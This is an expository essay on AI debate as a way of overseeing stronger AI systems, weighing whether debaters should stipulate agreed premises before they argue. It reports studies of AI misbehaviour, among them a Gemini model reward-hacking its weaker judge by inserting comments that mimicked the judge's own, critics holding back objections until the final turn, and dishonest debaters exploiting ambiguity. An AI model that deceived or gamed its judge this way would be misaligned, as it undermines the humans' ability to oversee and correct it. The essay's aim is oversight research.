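# Isolating the real points of disagreement in AI debate: should agreed premises be stipulated first?

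## AI debate and the proposal to settle agreed premises first

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. Under a proposed change, the two systems would first settle which premises they share and then argue only about the others, much as the parties to a court case can agree on facts before trial. It is an open question whether this would help the judge decide correctly, and the answer depends a good deal on what the two systems agree to.

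Debate belongs to a wider family of methods that researchers call scalable oversight. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the sort of case these methods are meant for, in which someone asks an AI system for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation but doesn't know the subject well enough to tell whether the report is correct. That person also can't give the good feedback that developers need to train the system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. The judge's approval went up while the share of correct answers went down. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and less than a third of the way through training it was doing so about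 90% of the time.

Consultancy is an alternative to debate in which a single model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a comparison for debate, and it is still the usual one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence and nobody else in the conversation had a reason to point it out.

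### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to supply that second party. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which agent wins this zero-sum game. One suggested instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge does not see everything the agents know, but when the question involves something too large to read, such as a huge image or a library of web pages, the agents may reveal small parts of it, and the rules must guarantee that those parts are genuine.

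The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists all the considerations for and against each place, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. The judge sees only one line of argument from a vast tree of possible ones. An agent that switches to a new line, as Alice would by suddenly proposing Hawaii, has in effect admitted that its first answer failed. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes debaters focusing in on "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until they reach a claim the judge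 can assess directly.

The case for debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit all the facts, while the opponent chooses which part to challenge and needs to find only one that fails. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that the two debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, has to say that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green above or below the spot. Each answer commits Bob to a new claim, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which Alice may reveal to the judge.

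The paper treated the assumption as something to test. It could fail if one debater is much stronger than the other, if the judge cannot follow even the last small step, or if the judge will not give up a false belief. It could also fail where a conclusion draws on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of evidence at a time. Obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, are a further difficulty.

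### Ten premises about a tutoring programme

A premise is a claim on which an argument's conclusion rests. Most arguments worth checking have several, and the two sides rarely quarrel over all of them. Suppose that a judge must decide whether an AI-written analysis shows that a tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores. One debater defends the analysis and the other attacks it. The analysis rests on ten premises:

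1. A lottery decided which pupils received tutoring.
2. The two groups had similar scores beforehand.
3. The tutored pupils attended most of their sessions.
4. The other pupils received no tutoring from the programme.
5. Both groups sat the same final test.
6. The markers did not know who had received tutoring.
7. The analysis records the marks correctly.
8. The gap between the two averages is too large to put down to chance.
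9. The pupils who dropped out before the final test did not differ from the rest.
10. The test suited the programme, in that it measured skill in the subject and did not merely repeat the tutors' exercises.

The debaters accept the first eight premises and dispute the last two. The ninth matters because dropouts can make a programme appear to work when it has no effect. For example, a hundred tutored pupils and a comparison group might both average 60 points if nobody left. If the weakest twenty tutored pupils, who would have averaged 40, leave before the test and nobody leaves the comparison group, the remaining eighty average 65 and the programme appears to have added five points.

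A disputed premise is a crux if settling it would change at least one side's conclusion, and a double crux if settling it would change both. The dropout premise is a crux for the defender, who would have to give up the analysis if the weakest pupils had left. It is not a double crux, because an attacker who lost on the dropouts would still object to the test. Whether the test premise is a crux depends on how one reads the question. If the question is only whether scores on that test rose, the premise may not matter, because tutors who drill their pupils on the test's own exercises may well raise those scores. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the word crux more widely in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, to include subquestions and disputed steps of inference as well as disputed premises.

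A stipulation is an agreement between the two sides to treat a premise as settled, so that neither has to prove it. With these terms the proposal becomes a short procedure:

1. The debaters, or a third party, list the premises on which the answer rests.
2. Each debater marks every premise as accepted or disputed.
3. The premises that both accept become stipulations. From then on neither debater may deny them or demand proof of them.
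4. The debaters argue about the disputed premises, or about the one that matters most.
5. The judge rules on what they have argued and, taking the stipulations as given, answers the original question.

Something close to this already appears in the 2018 paper, where Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has to check a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to four short statements about "functors" and "adjoints". Both debaters accept the first three, and Alice says that the fourth is false. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth follows from the other three, and can rule against her. Alice can't then deny the third statement, then the second, because she opened the debate by saying where the first mistake was.

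The paper also contains a case that is a problem for the proposal. Since a debate follows one path, an honest argument may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. For example, the judge in the tutoring case might suspect that head teachers had rigged the lottery. Once both debaters have stipulated that it was fair, neither has a reason to explain why they think so, and the judge has to either defer to them or ignore the agreement.

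### What stipulation might improve

The most modest benefit people may see in settling agreed premises first is that it saves attention, because the judge hears about two premises instead of ten. Attention is scarce in these experiments, and debaters can exploit that. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critic's statements in preliminary runs, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game in balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Under such a limit, a debater who does not have to defend the lottery or the marking can use all 150 words on the dropouts. But the saving is smaller than it looks, because good debaters would not have spent long on the lottery anyway, and somebody has to draw up the list of premises and go through it.

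Stipulation might also stop evasion, since a debater who is losing on the dropouts could no longer raise a new doubt about the markers, and then about the lottery, if both had been agreed. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of a binding commitment in a very simple setting. Two players, one honest and one lying, saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the game, the honest player won 74.4% of the time if the liar could leave the false answer open, and 88.9% if the liar had to name a digit in advance. But this rule bound the liar to the liar's own answer, whereas a stipulation binds both debaters to a shared claim. If that claim is false, the honest debater can't challenge it either.

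One of the two main strategies of the language model critic that Kenton and colleagues trained under word limits was to evade the problem by quibbling over its wording, for instance over whether the numbers should be real or complex. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Agreeing beforehand on what the question meant would have prevented it. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Debaters who learn only to win will probably not volunteer much agreement, so the second step of the procedure needs its own incentive.

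Accuracy is the benefit that matters for oversight, and a judge can finish sooner, after an orderly debate, and still be wrong. If the lottery was rigged and both debaters overlooked it, stipulation removes the chance for someone to notice. Such a false agreement, in which both sides accept a wrong premise, is a realistic worry for AI systems, since experimenters commonly use two copies of the same model as debaters, and copies are likely to share blind spots. Narrowing the debate too far is also risky. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* chooses not to have the judge focus on a single crux. It expects this to make the process less brittle, but accepts that some questions would become extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others perhaps impossible.

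### How accurate judges are under plain debate

Stipulating agreed premises has to improve on ordinary debate, whose benefits vary widely. Early experiments with language models hid a text from the judge, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when debaters could quote from a story the judge had not read. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got more accurate verdicts on the same kind of reading test by training the debaters against copies of themselves. But being able to quote a hidden text is a special advantage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who answers unaided, and found that debate had little or no advantage when the judge could see all the material.

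*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps such a fully informed judge. A stronger model solves a problem and argues for its solution. In debate, a critic then reads the solution and reports whether it agrees; consultancy omits this step. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

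Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. A pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points under one prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one. For the other two pairs, the difference was close to zero (+1.4 and −0.2 points). The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Extra argument from the same side did not have this effect. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant who argued separately (double consultancy) did not close the gap with debate.

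Success depended partly on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It also depended on the judge checking the critic's claims for itself, as judges did in the successful pairs. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those under debate, where it had begun to treat the critic as a witness and summarise what it said. A judge with that habit would presumably accept a stipulated premise just as readily.

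Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. For the three successful pairs this made no measurable difference, and the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94–99% of cases. On tasks like these, the useful step is for a competent critic to name a specific fault that the judge can check, which is close to naming a crux. This lends some support to the hope of saving attention. It is less encouraging about accuracy, because if later rounds hardly change the verdict, better discipline in those rounds will hardly change it either. The result may differ for an analysis with ten premises, whose faults are harder to check than a failing line of code.

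Debate may help more during training than a comparison of single verdicts suggests. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic raised the model's best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%. The larger benefit was that accuracy then held up as training continued, while the model without a critic got worse.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five experimental conditions and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three turns a side and at most 100 words a turn,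 and then chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not meaningfully change with consultancy (51.25% to 48.75%).

AI judges went through the same procedure. The table compares the AI judges that started without an induced belief with the human judges. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect; researchers usually require it to be below .05.

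| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves little weight. The small Gemma model's fall deserves more, because the model was right almost three times in four before debate and did no better than chance after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start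 from a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.13% to 8.08%.

The human result is more encouraging for oversight, though 57.6% is a modest score on a question with two options. The task was also far simpler than the tutoring case, since each debate concerned one factual statement rather than a chain of premises. No outside expert had verified the statements. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to argue in keeping with an assigned general stance, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards a shared position and repeated each other in different words. Debaters therefore had no way to record agreement with an opponent on a particular point.

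## How debate rules already handle claims that nobody disputes

An older set of debate rules let debaters record agreement. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people as a rehearsal for debates between AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes how the team came to require every debater to accept or contest each objection. An accepted objection became part of the debater's own argument, which is already a kind of stipulation. Anyone who wants debaters to agree on premises at the start therefore has to explain what that would add.

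One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both understood more physics than the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose such a high target because they wanted rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage.

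### Why free-text debates failed

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. The team worried that these judges were rushing, so it found better judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

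The honest debater was supposed to find the flaw in the opposing argument and keep the discussion on it, but the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or complain that it was too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which questions still needed an answer, and debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their best point. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater wrote "Excellent, we agree" and then asked whether the level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and responded with a new question. The agreement did little to help the honest debater, because nothing required the other side to reason from it.

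Cleverer judges would not necessarily have solved this problem. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

A dishonest debater who controlled the framing could also break the problem down in the wrong way, make a series of true claims, and arrive at a wrong answer. This is a problem for any scheme of stipulation, since an honest opponent would have to accept every one of those claims. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had set out a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it. The team responded by making the game symmetrical, so that both debaters would write at the same time, present their own case, and attack the other's.

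Free text can work better than this. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, argued about stories that the judge had not read. Judges could tell debaters what they still needed to show, and could end the debate when they wished. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. But these debaters could display certified quotations from the story, so a judge could hold an evasive debater to the text. A physics puzzle has no such text to quote. An accuracy of 84% would also have missed OpenAI's target.

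### Conceding or challenging an objection

The revised rules run as follows:

1. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, and the position and claims together may take up 250 characters.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and may object to particular claims or to the way they fit together. All of a debater's objections must fit into another 250 characters.
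3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and they start again from the first step.
5. The rounds stop when the debate reaches a depth fixed in advance, or when no challenged objection remains.
6. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

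The fourth step is recursion, which means starting a new, narrower round about one claim from the previous round. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. The next round covers the primes up to 10, of which the dishonest debater counts five and the honest debater four. In the round after that, they argue about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which the judge can settle by counting.

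A challenge is risky because the debater stakes the entire debate on one objection. The choice of objection also matters, and the team hadn't settled who should make it, so to be safe they let the dishonest debater choose. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano reviewed the work in *Debate update*, debaters had to give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to search a sound argument will find no mistake and lose.

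### What the judge infers from silence

Under these rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can accept as true any claim both debaters agree on, without asking for proof. This is almost the same as the proposal to stipulate agreed premises.

When the debaters have conceded every objection and could still have gone on to another round, the judge should also assume, under the instructions, that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded if argued and that the remaining claims have no obvious fault. The absence of an attack counts in a claim's favour, much as courts sometimes treat silence as an admission, because an opponent who knows the subject, wants to win and had the chance to object would have raised an easy objection. Barnes told Filan that a transcript need not convince anyone by itself. It convinces only a reader who assumes that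 the unchallenged answers were correct.

An unchallenged claim deserves more trust when the debaters had more rounds left in which to dispute it. In response to *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Christiano proposed that if the debaters have N+1 rounds left and challenge nothing, the judge should assume that each statement could have survived a debate of N rounds. If they have no rounds left, the judge should make a best guess, since nobody had a chance to object. Christiano conceded that the assumption would be false early in training, when debaters still miss obvious faults.

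Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their own instructions to the judge were wrong, because debaters concede for tactical reasons. In their example, a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and so gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that. Suppose the debater raises a mistaken objection on a side issue, which the judge would accept 20% of the time after a full argument. If the honest debater challenges it, the outcome of the whole debate depends on it, and the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. Conceding keeps that chance close to 90%, because the issue hardly matters. The honest debater therefore has reason to concede, and the judge concludes that the objection was probably sound, although the judge would have rejected it four times out of five after a full argument. The rules thus produce false agreement, and a debater who refused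 to concede false objections would win less often.

Silence can also mean that the opponent missed something. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that the judge got wrong and found that in 46% of them, the debater with the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Most of these debaters had competitive debate experience, and all of them could read the whole story.

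An opponent may also stay silent in order to object later. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) discusses AI critics that learned in training to hold back their best criticism until the final turn, when nobody can answer it. With such a critic, silence in the early rounds is not evidence of agreement. The post recommends a rule from American policy debate, a competitive school and university format, which forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. A commenter suggests a stricter version, in which debaters must make all their arguments in the first speech, except those that answer something new. A debater who didn't dispute a claim at first would then lose the right to dispute it later, so silence would be as binding as a stipulation.

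Another option is to give less weight to a debater's failure to dispute a claim. The protocol in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* allows a debate to end undecided if neither side has made a complete and convincing case, so a flawed argument doesn't win merely because the opponent missed the gap in it.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Recursion stopped debaters from dodging an objection, but it made it easier for them to shift between meanings of a claim. It is hard to state an unfamiliar idea precisely in 250 characters, and a judge who sees only one narrow part of an argument has little context. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another, it implies Y but is false. The debater can use the true reading when the opponent challenges X, and the other reading when the opponent challenges the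 inference. This closely resembles what philosophers call the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does come to displace more water, or the ice together with the air, which does not. The honest debater could try to explain the switch between these meanings, but this didn't work reliably in so little space. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

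A debater can use the same trick on any agreed claim. Two debaters who both accept the sentence "the iceberg's displacement increases" may have understood it differently, and one of them may later rely on whichever meaning helps their case.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, in up to 200 characters. The copy has no record of the debate since then, so its answer can't be tailored to later arguments. The opponent can ask the question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate and takes little of the judge's time.

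In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If it covers the ice alone, the water need not spill over, because total displacement may not have changed. If it includes the air, the claim that the whole thing sinks lower is false, since the air has escaped. If different copies of the opponent give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A debater who refuses to answer is harder to deal with, and the team could only hope that persistent evasion would look bad.

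*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a slightly different version of the idea. A debater may erase its opponent's memory of the current context and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

Barnes and colleagues note that debaters could also cross-examine each other before the main argument starts, to build a pool of claims that both accept and the judge can take as true. A debater who answered evasively about a claim would have trouble relying on it later. The OpenAI rules thus allowed something like stipulation at the start, but it was optional and covered only the claims a debater chose to ask about.

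Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures for the revised game, so it is hard to say how well the rules worked. People can't be copied, so human debaters had to approximate cross-examination, for instance by going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. In August 2020 the team was still recruiting people to try to break the protocol (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that obfuscated arguments could defeat it and that they had no fix. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed a different form of recursion to address this problem.

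### The tutoring case in both orders

If the weakest twenty of the hundred tutored pupils did leave before the final test, the analysis is wrong and the attacker is the honest debater.

Under the OpenAI rules, the debate opens with each side's case, not a list of ten premises. The defender claims that a lottery picked the tutored pupils, that they scored five points higher than the others on the final test, and that the gap is too large to put down to chance. At the same time, the attacker writes that the programme lost its weakest pupils. Each then objects to the other's case. The attacker objects that the five-point gap leaves out the pupils who dropped out and that the test copied the tutors' exercises. The defender concedes the objection about the test, because the question concerns only scores on that test, and challenges the one about dropouts. The second round deals only with the dropouts,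 and the judge decides it on evidence such as the earlier marks of the twenty who left.

The debaters explicitly agreed only once, when the defender accepted an objection that the attacker had chosen to raise. Nobody mentioned whether the markers knew who had received tutoring, or whether the analysis recorded the marks correctly. The judge presumes that neither is a problem because the attacker didn't object, but the attacker may never have checked either one.

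If the debaters stipulate first, they go through all ten premises, accept eight, and then argue about the dropouts and the test. The attacker has to consider the marking before agreeing to it, and may notice a fault they would otherwise have missed. For each agreed premise, the judge has two explicit acceptances instead of one debater's silence. The acceptances are better evidence than silence if the debaters checked the premises. If they agreed without checking so they could reach the disputed points sooner, the acceptances are no better than silence, though they look more reassuring to the judge.

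The wording of the second premise could cause trouble in either order. It says that the two groups had similar scores beforehand, which is true of the hundred pupils picked by the lottery but false of the eighty who stayed, because the weakest had left. The five-point gap exists only among the eighty. A defender can use "the tutored pupils" to mean the hundred when discussing similarity and the eighty when discussing the gap, just as "the iceberg" could include the air or leave it out.

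Stipulating the premise as it stands makes things worse, because the attacker gives up the right to deny it while the defender keeps both meanings. A stipulation that spelled out "the hundred pupils picked by the lottery" would prevent this. Under the OpenAI rules, the attacker would instead ask a saved copy of the defender whether "the tutored pupils" includes those who left. If it does, the claimed five-point gap has no support, because the leavers have no final marks, and if it doesn't, the groups were not similar to begin with.

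### Whether stipulating first is redundant

So far, stipulating agreed premises first may seem to add nothing. The judge already spends almost no time on claims that nobody attacks and treats agreed claims as true, and cross-examination settles what a claim means when somebody needs it settled.

Debaters also cannot list every premise of a large argument in advance. Barnes told Filan that she had once considered making debaters write down every claim they would want to use and then argue only by referring to the list. She gave this up as intractable because nobody can foresee every claim they may need against an opponent who is trying to catch them out. Her search for something with the same effect led to cross-examination. The difficulty depends on the length of the argument, though, and an analysis with ten premises is short enough to avoid it. When a reader of *Debate update* suggested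 that debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's, Barnes replied that this does work if the arguments are short enough, and that debates in practice would probably look much like it.

The better defence of early agreement is that it can settle wording and framing before either side knows which premise will decide the debate. A debater has less reason to fight for the strict or loose meaning of a term before knowing which one will help. The OpenAI team came to do something similar for the question itself. Some puzzles were ambiguous, and debaters could end up arguing about what they meant, so the team let them consult a "question-definer". This person knew no more physics than the judge, saw neither the debate nor the answer, and ruled on what the question meant. In the tutoring case, such a person could settle whether the objection about the test matters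 before the debaters spend a round on it.

Agreeing on the premises early helps less than it seems to. Debaters who have read the analysis already have a good idea of its weak points, so the defender will want loose wording about "the tutored pupils" from the beginning, and the attacker will have to notice it. Cross-examination offers much the same protection as early agreement, because a copy of the debater answers with only the knowledge it had when it made the statement. The debaters also need to clarify only the terms that cause trouble. Where the debaters are AI systems that can be copied, I expect cross-examination to provide most of this protection.

 

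Early agreement could even strengthen a misleading frame. If the list of premises comes from the analysis, the debaters are agreeing within its way of dividing up the problem, which compares the average marks of whoever sat the test. The OpenAI debates had already shown that individually true claims can lead to a wrong answer in this way. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to every round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. An honest debater who accepts all the individual claims can still take the debate to that question and explain why they mislead. A procedure that begins with stipulations must also let debaters argue about whether the premises support the conclusion, however many they have accepted.

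## Working out what two sides agree on and where they part

People who disagree often misjudge where they differ, which complicates the second step of the proposed procedure, in which each debater marks every premise as accepted or disputed. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, debated Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate paper. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky suggested they begin by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, using the height of a hand to show the level of disagreement. Yudkowsky went first, claiming that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled high disagreement and at once began to qualify the question. After this survey they discussed one subject, scalable oversight, in depth.

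This quickly revealed a large gap. But the two men listed only what they disputed, not what they agreed on, and the height of a hand doesn't show what kind of disagreement it is. Irving might have thought the technical problem was easier than Yudkowsky did, or that the institutions were more capable. People who study argument have developed several tools for making these distinctions, the oldest of which was developed for ancient courts.

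### Fact, definition, quality and jurisdiction

Hermagoras, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, developed a theory of stasis, the point on which the two sides of a case disagree. His book is lost, but Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), reports that he defined stasis as what lets people understand the matter in question and what both sides direct their proofs to. Cicero, in *De Inventione*, locates stasis in the first exchange between accuser and accused. The accuser says "You did so and so", and the accused either replies "I did not do so" or claims that the act was lawful.

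Cicero sorts disputes under four questions. The sides may differ about what happened. If they agree on that, they may differ about what to call it, such as whether stealing a sacred vessel from a private place is sacrilege or simple theft. If they agree on the name, they may differ about the quality of the act, such as whether it was just or useful. Finally, they may differ about whether the right person is bringing the right charge before the right court, which modern writers usually call jurisdiction. Cicero says there is no case if the sides differ on none of the four.

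The tutoring dispute can raise all four:

| Question | In the tutoring case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the weakest tutored pupils leave before the final test? | The earlier marks of the twenty who left |
| Definition | Do marks on a test that repeats the tutors' exercises count as "test scores"? | A ruling on what the question means |
| Quality | Is a gain of five points big enough to matter? | A standard for how much gain is worth having |
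| Jurisdiction | Must the judge decide whether the programme works, or only whether this analysis shows that it does? | The judge's instructions |

The right-hand column is the most useful one for a debate. Debaters who know which question they disagree on can avoid arguments that won't settle it, such as more evidence about the pupils when the dispute is over a definition, or a ruling on words when the dispute is over who dropped out. Cicero puts jurisdiction last, but here it should probably come first. If the school has lost the leavers' earlier marks, the analysis doesn't show that the programme worked, even if it did. Proving that similar tutoring succeeded elsewhere doesn't help the defender, because the judge was asked about this analysis.

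The order of the questions can mislead. *Institutio Oratoria* explains that a Roman defendant who argued only about the quality of an act admitted the facts, but an attacker who objects to the test has admitted nothing about the dropouts. Asking the four questions about each disputed premise is safer than asking them once about the whole debate. Quintilian allows for this, since a complex charge may contain several questions, each with its own stasis. One such charge in *Institutio Oratoria* accuses Lucius Varenus of procuring two murders and a wounding.

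The categories were never fixed. Quintilian lists rival schemes with two, three or four headings. Cornelius Celsus put the question of whether stealing private money from a temple is sacrilege under "whether a thing is", while another scheme put it under quality. Two debaters could likewise disagree about whether the test premise raises a question of fact or of definition. That disagreement does little harm if they can still say what would settle the premise, which is the part worth writing down.

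### Starting points that both sides may use

Stasis theory helps locate a dispute but doesn't cover what the two sides should do with everything they agree on. Pragma-dialectics, which the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed from the 1980s onwards, addresses this. It describes how people could resolve a difference of opinion by argument alone, in an ideal discussion with four stages. In the confrontation stage the parties establish that they differ. In the opening stage they decide who will defend what, under which rules and from which shared starting points. The argumentation and concluding stages follow.

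The confrontation stage distinguishes doubting a claim from denying it. An attacker who merely doubts that the dropouts resembled the other pupils has nothing to prove and can wait for the defender to produce evidence. An attacker who claims that the weakest pupils left also has a burden of proof. If a list marks the ninth premise only as "disputed", the judge can't tell which position the attacker took, and so doesn't know what to conclude if neither side produces the dropouts' marks.

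Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rule on starting points forbids a party to deny a premise that both have accepted, or to falsely present a premise as accepted. The stipulation procedure includes only the first prohibition, but the second is just as important. Suppose the attacker has agreed that the groups were alike when all hundred people are counted, but has not agreed to this for the eighty who sat the final test. A defender who writes "since we agree that the groups were alike" about those eighty is falsely presenting a premise as accepted.

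When one party challenges a claim, both check whether it is on their list of shared starting points. If it isn't, they can check it by a method they agreed on during the opening stage, such as consulting a reference book or making an observation together. In the tutoring case, the debaters could agree in advance to use the school's register to determine how strong the twenty leavers were. Agreeing on how to check a premise seems safer than agreeing on the premise itself, since two debaters who shared a mistaken belief about the leavers would still discover their mistake when they checked the register.

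The theory has no judge. The discussion ends when one party withdraws its claim or the other withdraws its doubt, and only they need to accept a starting point. The philosophers Harvey Siegel and John Biro have objected that agreement of this kind doesn't justify anything, because two people can reason faultlessly from a premise that neither has grounds to believe. The objection is much stronger in AI debate than in a private discussion, because debaters who reason from a shared error can mislead the judge they are there to inform, while two friends would mislead only themselves.

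### What each side has put on record

A rule against denying accepted premises requires a record of what each side has accepted. Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, described such a record in *Fallacies* (1970). In his model dialogues, each participant has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they currently stand by. Speakers add each statement they make to their own store. In one of his systems, the statement also enters the listener's store unless the listener's next move is to deny it, declare "no commitment" or ask why. Asking why delays the entry until the listener accepts the reasons. Participants can later remove a statement from their own store by declaring "no commitment".

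If the defender says that the markers didn't know who had received tutoring, and the attacker replies only about the dropouts, both stores then contain the claim about the markers. OpenAI's judge also drew on an opponent's silence, but used it to judge whether a claim was true. An entry in a commitment store only limits what a participant can consistently say afterwards.

Hamblin deliberately separated commitment from belief. People may accept a claim for the sake of argument, or because they have more to lose than gain by contesting it, like the honest debater who concedes a mistaken objection on a side issue. The separation suits AI debate rather well because nobody can reliably tell what a language model believes, but a simple program can keep its commitment store, and a judge can compare each new statement with the entries. However, a claim's presence in both stores shows only that the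 debaters won't argue about it.

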